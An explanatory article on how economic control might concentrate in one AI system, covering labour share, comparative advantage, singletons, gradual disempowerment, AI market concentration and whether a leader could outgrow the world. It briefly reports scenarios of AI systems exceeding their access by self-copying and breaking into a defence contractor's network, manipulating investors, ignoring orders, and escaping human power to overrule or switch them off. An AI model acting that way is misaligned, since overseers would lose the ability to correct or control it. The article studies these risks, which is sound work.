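# Concentration of economic control in a single AI system and the loss of human economic agency

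## What economic control and economic agency mean

The concentration of economic control in a single AI system is a possible future in which one system, usually running as many copies at once, does or directs most of an economy's production and trade. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers study it because people in such an economy might no longer be able to earn a living, or to influence events, by competing with the system. No such economy exists, but the scenario can be described fairly exactly because much of the reasoning about it is ordinary economics.

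In an economy controlled by a single AI system, that system would design a kettle, run the factory that makes it and the steel mill that supplies the factory, set the price, deliver the kettle and settle the claim when the element burns out. It would do the same for houses, medicines, legal advice and the next generation of factory machinery. People, and firms that relied on them, could still make kettles, but not at a price anyone would pay. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes a similar economy, in which AI systems design and run warehouses, factories and data centres, write most code, do most trades and run most investment firms, and people who still work in these fields rely on AI to understand what is going on. Christiano refers to AI systems in the plural. Concentration in a single system requires a further step, which depends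 largely on what counts as one system.

### What counts as one system

An AI model is a large file of numbers. Anyone with the file and enough compute (the processing capacity AI runs on) can run thousands of copies at the same time. So "one AI runs the economy" could describe three different situations.

A single company or state might run all the copies of an AI system. The copies may specialise and even bargain with one another, but they answer to the same owner, as the branches of a bank do, and whoever directs that owner has control.

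Or the system might have no owner in any useful sense. It allocates steel, electricity and factory time, and no human can change its aims, overrule it or switch it off, so control is again concentrated in one place, this time in the system itself.

Or many rivals might use the same model. Suppose two airlines both run it, and each airline's copies set fares to take passengers from the other. There are still as many centres of decision as there are owners, and a passenger who dislikes one airline can fly with the other. This is closer to every haulage firm buying the same make of lorry than to a single firm doing all the haulage.

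Being identical does not by itself make copies of an AI a single agent. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical household assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection, works alongside agents built on other companies' models, and ends up breaking into a defence contractor's network. To address whether the assistant is one agent or eighteen, the paper distinguishes "thin" identity, which ties an AI's actions to a human who is answerable for them, from "thick" identity, which picks out which AIs form a lasting unit with coherent goals. Thin identity is enough to locate control when one company owns every copy. If no human is in charge, thick identity is what matters, because copies that begin alike and then acquire different tasks, memories and aims would amount to a population with conflicting interests. The idea of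 an uncontrolled system that runs the economy therefore tacitly assumes that its copies keep working towards the same ends.

The boundaries between these situations can also move. A developer that rents its model to rival airlines from its own servers can raise the price or cut one of them off, and to that extent the rivals are less independent than they look. People can also lose control of a system that somebody still owns on paper. Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019) describes investors who own shares in ever more profitable companies while advisers manipulate them into believing that their money has an effect, and military leaders whose orders are ignored.

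People could still be at risk if AI had many owners. Ten thousand competing AI-run firms could underbid a bookkeeper just as thoroughly as one could. But competition would leave people with somebody else to buy from, borrow from or appeal to.

### The channels of economic agency

Economic agency is a person's power to affect their own life and the economy by working, owning, buying, starting a business or refusing to take part. People would not lose all of these abilities at once, because only some of them require a person to be better or cheaper than the alternative.

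A person's ability to sell their work depends on the alternatives, because an employer hires a person when that person costs less than the next-best way of getting the job done. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays on AI and political power, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine regard labour as most people's main source of power, and they expect AI to remove it across nearly all paid tasks. They allow that politics may be an exception, since they guess that most people will want human politicians.

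Founding a firm depends on competitiveness even more. Drago and Laine argue that founders can succeed today because talent is hard to buy. Investors often cannot recognise it, it is scarce, and the most gifted people tend to have commitments that make them hard to hire. A few people with an idea can therefore beat well-funded competitors. If an AI could do what the founder does, anyone with enough money could copy it, and an investor could turn cash directly into hundreds of AI-run start-ups. For now, as Drago and Laine acknowledge, AI tools have the opposite effect because they let small teams do more without hiring. Founding a firm may well become easier before it becomes harder.

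Ownership, unlike work, does not depend on skill. A shareholder collects dividends whether or not she could do any job in the company. But most people buy assets with their wages, so when wages decline, ownership remains available mainly to those who already have assets. Buying goods and services also takes income rather than skill, and most households get their income from work. If there is only one seller, buyers can still choose what and how much to buy, but not from whom.

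People can also refuse to work or buy. A strike works when replacing the strikers is slow or expensive, so it depends on the value of their work. A boycott works when the buyers' spending matters to the seller and they can get the goods elsewhere. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) counts both among the ways people can influence an economy that needs them. Their value is hard to measure with statistics because most of their effect comes from the possibility of a strike or boycott, even when none takes place. Richard Ngo makes the general point in *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* (2026). He defines autonomy roughly as being able to survive and pursue one's plans even when others act against one. He argues that economists, who reason about small changes from the present position, overlook how far power depends on the worst case. He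 gives the example of American industry, where moving factories abroad was efficient but left even most US military supply chains dependent on Chinese production.

Kulveit and colleagues give two figures for the United States as a baseline for what is at stake. About 60% of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything the economy produces in a year) goes to labour, and about 70% of GDP is consumer spending. These shares should not be added together, because they measure the same output in two ways, first as income and then as spending. For example, a nurse's salary counts towards the first figure when the hospital pays her and towards the second when she buys groceries.

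Both numbers change over time. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Productivity and Costs* (2026), put the labour share, the part of income that workers receive as pay, at 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since its series began in 1947. That series covers only nonfarm business, so the 52.7% can't be compared with the 60% figure. The comparable figure for early 2000 was 63.9%, as quoted by Crosby (2026) in *A new low for American workers*. AI did very little paid work for two decades after 2000, so the decline since then can't all be attributed to AI automation. The consumer share has moved much faster. *Shares of gross domestic product* (2025), from the St. Louis Federal Reserve's data service FRED, puts it at 69.3% in 1940 and below 54% in 1942, when the government was buying for the war. Household consumption hardly fell, because GDP was growing so quickly. Consumers' share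 of an economy can evidently fall sharply within two years without consumers becoming much poorer.

### Absolute and comparative advantage

So far "competitive" has meant cheaper or better, but within that meaning economists distinguish absolute from comparative advantage. A producer has an absolute advantage over another in a good if it can make the good with fewer resources, and a comparative advantage if it gives up less of other output to make the good than the other would.

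Suppose that in a day Ana can bake 12 loaves or sew 6 shirts, while Ben can bake 4 loaves or sew 1 shirt. Ana has the absolute advantage in both. But Ben has the comparative advantage in baking, because he gives up only a quarter of a shirt for each loaf he bakes, while Ana gives up half a shirt. Both gain if they trade three loaves for one shirt. In the time Ben would take to sew a shirt, he can bake four loaves, trade three of them for a shirt and keep the fourth. Ana gets three loaves for a shirt she sewed in the time she would have taken to bake two.

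If Ana is replaced by an AI system, the example shows why an AI being better at everything does not by itself imply that nobody will trade with people. However, Ben's bread is cheaper than Ana's only while his daily pay is less than a third of what a day of her time costs. Once copies of Ana are cheap to run, this limit on Ben's pay may fall below what he needs to buy food. The kettle scenario should therefore be read to mean that nobody can do the work more cheaply at a wage a person could live on.

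### From the singleton to gradual disempowerment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". This agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and has effective control over the main features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that nothing else could threaten or thwart. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, and that a good one could end arms races and other problems that independent powers cannot solve among themselves.

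A singleton differs from a single dominant system in the economy. A singleton might leave millions of independent firms and households to do as they liked. A company whose AI made nearly everything would not be a singleton as long as some government could tax it or break it up. Bostrom's definition also covers a world with no ruler, where every advanced society has come to hold the same values. Rival owners who all relied on one model might drift towards a similar state.

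Bostrom mentioned a decisive technological lead as one route to a singleton. Christiano's 2019 essay described a slower path, in which AI systems get better and better at pursuing whatever is easy to measure, such as profit or reported satisfaction, and human reasoning gradually loses its influence over where society is going. In this scenario, people do get richer for a while, and there may be no moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. At the end of 2024, Laine, writing as L Rudolf L, argued in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* that AI able to replace labour would weaken society's reasons to care about people and further entrench existing powers. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can.) A revised version became part of *The Intelligence Curse*.

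"Gradual Disempowerment", a January 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues, gave the slow path its name and distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off but control a shrinking share of resources and decisions. If an economy grows tenfold while people's income only doubles, their share of the total could fall from 60% to 12% even though they can afford more than before. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich, for instance because automated industry outbids them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment can lead to absolute disempowerment, since people with a smaller share of income are easier to outbid.

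*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants in practice, looks at the early stages and links individual reliance on AI to the wider process. It suggests that people will probably compete first with teams of humans and AI assistants, and only later with AI agents working alone. If so, some workers gain influence at first.

### Why a prosperous outcome might still be a catastrophe

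Writers on AI risk call an event an existential catastrophe if it permanently destroys most of the value that humanity's future could have had. Extinction is the obvious example. A peaceful world with rising incomes seems very unlike extinction, so the claim that it might also be an existential catastrophe needs an argument.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states have served people tolerably well in large part because they needed people to function. If that need disappeared, people's welfare would depend on the discretion of whoever or whatever was in control. Incomes might rise for decades under such an arrangement without being secure. *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the version of their paper for a machine-learning conference, adds that the process could end in extinction because human flourishing uses substantial resources.

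Bostrom's second argument is that a bad singleton is harder to repair than a bad state. When one state among many adopts a ruinous system, its rivals overtake it, some of its people leave, and better ideas and techniques arrive from abroad. None of this can happen under a singleton, because there is no society outside it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accordingly counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and have no realistic means of getting it back. Ordinary delegation does not count, because people who delegate usually keep some way to change the instructions or dismiss the delegate.

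Another view is that influence matters for its own sake. The best outcome Drago and Laine can foresee is a much richer, more unequal and unusually static version of Norway, where everyone lives well but nobody without capital can hope to affect the wider world. Many people would accept this outcome, but Drago and Laine think it would lack something important.

*Gradual disempowerment*, an overview of the problem by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, raises several doubts: humans might flourish under benevolent AI management, they might one day choose to hand over the future, and advanced AI may help to solve this problem if other dangers from AI are avoidable. The charity says it is very uncertain how likely the various scenarios are. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over several anonymous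 rounds. Those who assessed the concentration of power through AI gave it, on average, an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, or 11% if governments and companies take practical precautions. These estimates don't establish how likely humans are to lose economic agency to a single AI system, because the question covered any concentration of power and resources, and a financial loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, which is a far lower bar than a permanent loss of influence.

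The argument from repair seems the strongest of the three because it does not depend on valuing influence for itself. It assumes only that a controller might make mistakes or might change. Someone certain that the controller would stay competent and kind could reject the argument, though it is difficult to see what evidence could justify that certainty before people had lost the means to correct the controller.

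## Whether one supplier could come to dominate AI

For one system to run most of an economy, its supplier would normally have to outcompete every other supplier. Economists say a market "tips" when one firm comes to dominate several competitors, as happened in web search. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) ask whether the market for AI models will tip too. They found that its cost structure favours concentration, but that closely matched suppliers were competing fiercely at the time. Two years later, good evidence still supports both findings.

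### Why size pays

A company trains a leading model once, at great expense, and can then answer each question for very little. Suppose training costs $10 billion and each answer costs one cent in chips and electricity. A supplier that sells a trillion answers must recover two cents on each, one for training and one for running the model. A rival with an equally good model and a tenth of the sales must recover eleven cents. At a price of five cents, the first supplier makes $30 billion and the second loses $6 billion. Because the same model can edit text, check code and give health advice, the larger supplier can also spread its training costs over many industries.

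Rising training costs also reduce the number of suppliers a market can support. If customers pay $100 billion a year more than the models cost to run, the market can support ten suppliers when keeping up costs each of them $10 billion a year, but only two when it costs $50 billion. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on compute for leading models had roughly tripled every year for fifteen years. They think this increasingly pushes the market towards natural monopoly, where one firm can serve it more cheaply than several. But the market is growing too, and they leave open whether it will grow faster than training costs. The argument also weakens as AI takes on longer jobs. A model that works on a problem for hours uses far more compute than one that answers a question, and even a large supplier has to pay for that compute again for every customer.

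Customers can strengthen a leading supplier by using its product, since their conversations become training data for the next version. This effect seems modest. Korinek and Vipra note that such data is not the main source of improvement, and they cite a result by the economist Joshua Gans that learning from data can favour the firm that is behind, if each extra batch improves the product much less than the last. A chatbot also doesn't become much more useful to someone when a friend joins, as a social network does. Habit probably matters more. At the end of 2023 OpenAI's models, sold by OpenAI and by Microsoft, accounted for 69% of spending on generative AI. A year later OpenAI still had a large lead in users and revenue, although several rivals had models about as good.

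The market for chips was far more concentrated. Korinek and Vipra quote an estimate that Nvidia had 98% of sales of the graphics processors that data centres used for AI in early 2024. Nvidia sold to all the leading developers, so its dominance did not by itself favour any of them. Competition would suffer if one developer bought so many chips that the others ran short, or if a company that owned chips or data centres kept them for its own models. Microsoft was then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider while building competing models, and Korinek and Vipra thought it could use that position to strangle OpenAI. Researchers also want to work where they have enough compute to run large experiments, and a newcomer has to pay them extra to move.

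### AI that helps to build its successor

A developer whose internal models are better than its competitors' can use them to build the next model faster and so pull further ahead, as long as progress does not get harder too quickly. Korinek and Vipra call this the intelligence feedback loop, and web search had no equivalent.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into stages. A more capable model supplies more research labour, the extra labour increases total research effort, and the extra effort produces a still more capable model. The increase in effort is smaller if experiments also need scarce compute. If any stage is weak enough, each turn of the loop adds less than the one before, and progress does not keep accelerating.

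Even a strong feedback loop, in which AI speeds up AI research, need not produce a monopoly. Suppose two developers are on the same path, six months apart, and their scores on some index of ability rise by 15 points a year. The follower trails by 7.5 points. If AI doubles each developer's pace of research once it reaches a certain score, the follower ends up 15 points behind, but still six months behind. For the delay to grow, the leader must have something the follower can't get in time, such as chips, customers or unpublished methods. However, a constant delay may still leave the leader with a large advantage if six months at the new pace brings as much progress as several years at the old one.

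Most of the public evidence on the loop comes from one company, Anthropic. In September 2026 it reported that its model Claude led about 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records, had Claude investigate how people and AI carried them out, and had a separate copy of Claude grade the degree of automation. Anthropic found no area of work in which Claude operated with full autonomy. The rise is too steep to dismiss as an artefact of the grading, although Claude was in effect grading its own work. Without comparable figures from other developers, the rise can't establish that Anthropic was gaining on them.

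METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined AI's effect on the speed of progress in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It had unusually deep access to the company. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's main result was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is roughly a doubling of the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already met that threshold.

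Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. A company would have little reason to hide methods that its rivals could not copy. The redactions therefore suggest that rivals could gain Anthropic's advantage if they saw how it works, and that Anthropic can slow them by keeping this secret.

Davidson's main doubt concerns compute. Progress at Anthropic doubled although growth in its training compute did not speed up, which counts against the view that extra research labour is nearly useless without extra chips. It is still consistent with the milder view that chips will cap the acceleration at several times today's pace. If chips are the limit, a competitor with a weaker model but more chips can keep competing. Otherwise, having the best model may be enough for one supplier to dominate. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET,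 a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that it may be hard to detect or rule out a runaway in advance. Nearly all the evidence on automated AI research consists of what companies choose to release.

### How rivals catch up

OpenAI seemed to be winning the AI market in 2023, but its lead soon shrank. When Korinek and Vipra circulated the first draft of their paper that September, they described OpenAI's GPT-4 as having a significant technical lead. Fourteen months later, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4. One of them, Elon Musk's xAI, had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. When users compared answers without regard to brand, they could be expected to prefer OpenAI's best model to Google's only about 55% of the time. Prices had fallen close to running costs, as economists expect when firms sell near-identical products and keep undercutting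 one another.

Some of this catching up came from published research. Until late 2022 most developers described their methods fairly openly. They have since become much more secretive, so rivals can learn less from their publications, though staff who change employers still carry knowledge with them.

A challenger can also train a new model on the leading model's answers to a very large number of questions. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, treat this as one instance of a general problem in which information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition drives its price towards zero. They conclude that only firms with market power will be able to profit from information, and that concentration could continue until very few firms, or only one, remain. That seems too strong for anything a developer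 sells to the public, since rivals can copy from powerful firms too. It is more persuasive for information that outsiders never see, including the output of a model used only inside the company.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit what a leading supplier can charge for similar work. Meta gave away its Llama models partly because it made its money from advertising and partly because it had started late. Vincent and colleagues point out that open models disperse power only if they keep up with the best closed ones, and that running them profitably still takes capital.

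Business customers can use one supplier for programming and another for correspondence, and move work between them when prices change. Households are less flexible, because a flat monthly fee discourages them from paying for two assistants. Some investors also back several competing developers, and Korinek and Vipra list Nvidia and Microsoft among them. OpenAI tried to stop this in October 2024 by asking its investors not to fund its rivals, but Microsoft and Nvidia announced investments in Anthropic a year later. Sellers of chips and cloud services have a reason to want more than one large customer.

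### The market in late 2026

By December 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had the strongest public models. The best open-weight models were Chinese and some months behind. Epoch AI (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models roughly tied on its index of benchmarks, though Anthropic's did clearly better on tasks taken from Epoch's own work. So no single supplier dominated the market, but few developers were competing at the top, even though 16 had models that passed GPT-4. A lag of some months is also a larger gap in capability when progress is faster.

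Revenue gives a similar picture. OpenAI's annualised revenue (a recent month's sales times twelve) was about $50 billion at the end of November and had barely changed in two months, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026), put OpenAI and Anthropic together at $100 billion by July, so it is unlikely that either was far larger than the other. Exact shares are hard to establish because Anthropic's figure includes the full value of sales through partners and OpenAI's lower figure does not. OpenAI also reportedly took in $10 billion in the third quarter and lost more than that. Korinek and Vipra describe digital platforms losing heavily for years before a shake-out left one or a few survivors, so these losses don't show that competition is healthy. They could equally mean that no developer has enough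 market power to charge what its models cost.

Figures for compute are harder to turn into market shares, since the best public estimates cover individual sites. SpaceX, which owns xAI, had the largest AI data centre, but this had not been enough to put xAI in the lead. Musk said in November that xAI's forthcoming model was not as good as one of Anthropic's. A shortage of compute may affect competition more than a surplus does. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's. If the makers of the best open-weight models can't get chips, the main source of free alternatives could fall further behind.

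In November OpenAI published a record of its models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before the later training that turns it into an assistant. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the data for OpenAI's models since 2022. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

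A curve like that could come from a runaway leader or from a company recovering from a setback. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. The Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader indices of capability show no matching break in trend. Loss can also fail to reflect the capabilities customers pay for. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149; much of the difference came from later training. Anthropic has since published a falling curve of its own, in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing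 the frontier*. OpenAI's published numbers show acceleration at one company but are little evidence of its lead. They can't be used to rank it against other companies because the test text was OpenAI's own private code.

All these comparisons may leave out the models that matter most. Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies held models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only. Customers cannot switch to a model kept for internal use, and competitors cannot train on its answers, but its owner can still use it for research. A lead could therefore grow for some time without appearing in prices, benchmarks or market shares. Two companies reportedly had such models, which is some evidence against a single hidden leader, though nobody outside the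 companies knows how their models compare.

### Keeping several suppliers

Competition authorities have acted mainly on the parts of the AI market that resemble older markets. Their most familiar tool, merger control, has been hard to apply. In March 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that it could not investigate Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not acquired control. Companies can also take over most of what is valuable in a competitor without buying it. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of Inflection AI's staff alongside a $650 million licensing deal, and in December 2025 Nvidia made a similar arrangement with Groq, a rival chip designer. Korinek and Vipra want authorities to have stronger powers to stop deals in advance, since people keep what they learned from a merger even if a court later undoes it.

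Other measures aim to keep more than one supplier available to customers. In September 2025 the US judge Amit Mehta, ruling on Google's monopoly in web search, declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but he required it to share some search data with qualified competitors and barred exclusive distribution deals for search and for its AI assistant, Gemini. In January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must let other companies' AI services use the Android features that Gemini uses. The next month it told Meta that it intended to make the company readmit competing AI assistants to WhatsApp while an investigation continued. Interoperability of this kind makes customers less likely to stay with one supplier out of habit, but it doesn't reduce the cost of training a model.

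Public computing projects are small compared with private ones. A California law passed in September 2025 set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for universities and start-ups, but it would not let them train a leading model. Bargaining between companies has had more effect. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's new computing contracts, and with it much of the leverage that had worried Korinek and Vipra.

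Proposals for data policy conflict. Korinek and Vipra favour public datasets and, in some cases, compulsory data sharing, which make entry cheaper. Vincent and colleagues want writers, researchers and other producers of information to bargain collectively with AI companies over its use. That would spread income and influence more widely, but new developers might find it harder to pay than established ones.

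None of these cases addresses the feedback loop in research. Korinek and Vipra suggest that developers should have to share research results and give outsiders prompt access to their most capable tools. Companies with internal-only models are doing nearly the opposite. Regulation may also come too late. The Digital Markets Act, the European Union's law on dominant online platforms, generally requires a company to meet the criteria for dominance for three years before the stricter rules apply. xAI went from nothing to the top three in less than half that time, and a leader whose research has doubled in speed might pull away just as quickly.

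### Whether a race would be more dangerous

Some people who worry about AI safety would rather have one careful developer than several hurried ones, because developers who fear falling behind competitors have a reason to shorten tests and release models they don't understand. Korinek and Vipra, who otherwise favour competition, accept that open release may become indefensible if models pose severe risks, and that safety may then have to take priority over keeping the market competitive.

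Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues ranked both the concentration of power and racing between developers or states among the five most severe dangers. They gave racing a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, close to their estimate for the concentration of power. When they assumed practical precautions were in place, only their estimate for the concentration of power stayed above 10%. This suggests that racing is somewhat easier to mitigate, but the estimates are too uncertain to put much weight on the difference.

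Developers might also slow down together without merging. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that each company commit to common limits, based on pretraining loss and other measures, and not pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he accepted that publishing OpenAI's figures would help competitors see where it stood, but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it. Common limits would also work against tipping, since followers could catch up while the leader waited. But a leader could also use the wait to work on later stages of training or find better methods, as Lorica notes in discussing Anthropic's response, and might emerge further ahead. Developers would also have to persuade competition authorities, because an agreement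 among rivals to hold back a product looks much like a cartel.

The argument for having a single AI developer depends on a careful company winning. Low average costs, plentiful chips, secrecy and fast automated research all help a company dominate, but a company can have all of them without being careful. The prospect of a monopoly could also make competing developers more reckless, since coming second would be worth so little.

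## How a lead in AI could grow into most of the world's output

A company could dominate AI and still account for very little of the economy. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were together taking in $100 billion a year, about a thousandth of what the world produces. To reach most of the world's output, a leader's share would have to keep rising, and in ordinary economic growth being ahead doesn't make that happen. Tom Davidson argues in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that AI could change this. The paper, published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, mainly considers countries, which Davidson thinks are more likely than companies to outgrow the rest of the world.

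### When size makes growth faster

Over recent history countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. If two economies grow at the same exponential rate, the ratio between them never changes. A country eight times as large as its neighbour will still be eight times as large in a century. Davidson considers what happens if growth instead follows this formula, where Y0 is an economy's starting size, t is the number of years and k is a constant:

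Y(t) = Y0 / (1 - k Y0 t)

An economy on this path has a growth rate proportional to its size, so an economy twice as large as another has twice the growth rate.

Suppose the leader starts with an output of 60, the follower starts with 40, and k is 1/6000. At first they grow by 1% and 0.67% a year, and their shares change slowly for decades. After 50 years the leader produces 120 and the follower 60, so the leader's share has risen from 60% to 67%. By year 90 the figures are 600 and 100, and the leader has 86%. By year 99 they are 6,000 and 118, and it has 98%. In year 100 the formula gives the leader an infinite output, which is impossible, so the formula no longer applies by then. The follower keeps growing throughout and reaches every level of output exactly 50 years after the leader did, but as growth speeds up, the same 50-year lag produces a larger gap in output.

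Davidson also gives a version that avoids infinities. If the leader starts out 50% larger and both economies grow at 3%, the leader is about 14 years ahead. If growth later accelerates until output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead equals seven doublings, which makes the leader 128 times as large as the follower. This requires growth to become fast while the delay between the two economies stays the same, but growth doesn't have to accelerate forever.

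Growth could depend on an economy's size if AI and robots could do the work. Today, investment can give a country more machines but not more workers. If AI and robots could replace workers, the country could spend its output on more of them, and they would produce more output. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, describe such an economy by Y = A K^β, where Y is output, K is the stock of capital (including AI), A is the level of technology, and β measures how strongly output responds to capital. Research raises A, although new ideas get harder to find. Growth is faster than exponential if r + β is greater than 1, where r measures how much technology eventually improves when research spending rises. If doubling the capital doubles output, β is 1 and any positive r is enough. Using published estimates of how quickly ideas get harder to find, Erdil and Besiroglu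 calculate that the condition holds for β as low as 0.68.

They give about even odds that this century will see widespread automation followed by growth of over 30% a year. However, very fast growth doesn't necessarily favour the larger economy. In another of their models, technology stands still, an AI worker costs about $15,000, and a country that invests a fifth of its income can grow by 30% a year. Because that growth is exponential, two countries that invested at the same rate would keep their relative sizes. Davidson's argument therefore also depends on research contributing to growth. It depends on most economists being wrong, too. As Damon Binder acknowledges in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series on how fast an automated economy could expand, most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at best.

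### Trade, suppliers and breakaway groups

The example above treats each economy as closed. If countries trade, they grow as a bloc. The United States produces about 25% of world output, and if it tried to outgrow the world alone, the countries that produce the other 75% could trade with each other and outgrow it. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest.

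Davidson thinks a country ahead in AI might come to produce most of the world's output. Britain's share of world output rose from 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900, and if the ratio of American output to everyone else's also rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the American share would be just over 70%. The comparison is weak because Britain's rise took four centuries and never brought it close to a majority. A bloc is a more plausible candidate, because the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia already produce about half of the world's output between them.

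No country is self-sufficient either. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that advanced chip factories depend on, and the United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows before it could replace those machines. Davidson imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts output everywhere to a third. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and if its economy then doubled every year, it would recover its losses in about 19 months. The leader could also separate gradually, or use the threat of separation to get better terms. Davidson concludes that a leader might well accept these losses. But his example assumes that both sides lose the same share of output. If the break stopped the leader's chip production, it would also stop the growth the leader needed to recover.

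Another objection is that a winning bloc might itself split. If a hundred people had equal shares of the economy, 51 of them could form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind, but then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson replies that people might take the risk anyway, that a shared ideology might hold the bloc together, that AI might make binding promises possible, and that a single country has a government which can stop part of it from breaking away. The last reply seems the strongest. It applies even better to a company, whose departments can't leave with their share of the assets. A promise never to split is harder to believe when it comes from a group of democracies that change governments every few years.

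### Copying the leader

Trade and dependence on suppliers raise the share a leader needs and the price it has to pay. Technological diffusion is the spread of a leader's technology to others through trade, copying, hiring or theft. It is a more serious obstacle because it stops an economy's growth from depending on its size. If the follower in the example could use all the leader's technology as soon as it appeared, both would grow at the same rate and the split would stay at 60 to 40.

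Followers have often grown by copying. Japan and later China grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting technology that already existed. In AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model partly on training techniques that American companies had developed. Davidson thinks OpenAI made similar systems much easier to build just by announcing its o1 model with a graph of how performance improved when the model had more time to compute. Followers can also more easily afford to use what they copy, because running a model has become much cheaper. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a critique of the idea that a country can keep a lasting lead in AI by moving fast, the price of a million tokens (short pieces of text) fell from $20 in November 2022 to seven cents in under two years.

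The leader's own companies also have reasons to spread its technology. A firm that sells robots abroad makes its country richer, but the buyers can reverse-engineer the robots, and the country's share of future output falls. To prevent this, a government would have to forbid many profitable sales. This would also be difficult because most of the world's factories, manual workers and raw materials are outside whichever country leads. In Davidson's example, an American AI instructs workers in a German factory, which produces the first advanced robots. Those robots build more, and the new industry grows in Germany. If the US government banned the service, American AI companies would lose much of their revenue and Chinese competitors might take over the business.

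Competition among AI suppliers would determine who profits from the German factory. A single supplier could charge a monopoly price and keep most of the gains, wherever the robots were. If several suppliers competed, the German firm might keep most of the gains.

Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a large and well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely case is a group of allies extending today's export controls on chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in a coup might also try, using obedient AI systems to help control trade.

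In the discussion that followed the essay, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed. He argued that people leak, spy and reverse-engineer products at human speed, so if the leader's progress became a hundred times faster, a product would be long obsolete by the time engineers elsewhere had copied it. He added that fewer people would know anything worth leaking, because AI systems would be doing the research. Davidson answered that AI should speed up copying as much as invention, since the copier starts with more clues. Kokotajlo replied that this assumes the follower has AI of similar quality, which a follower six months behind in a very fast race would not have. Davidson accepted that copying might well be too slow in such a race.

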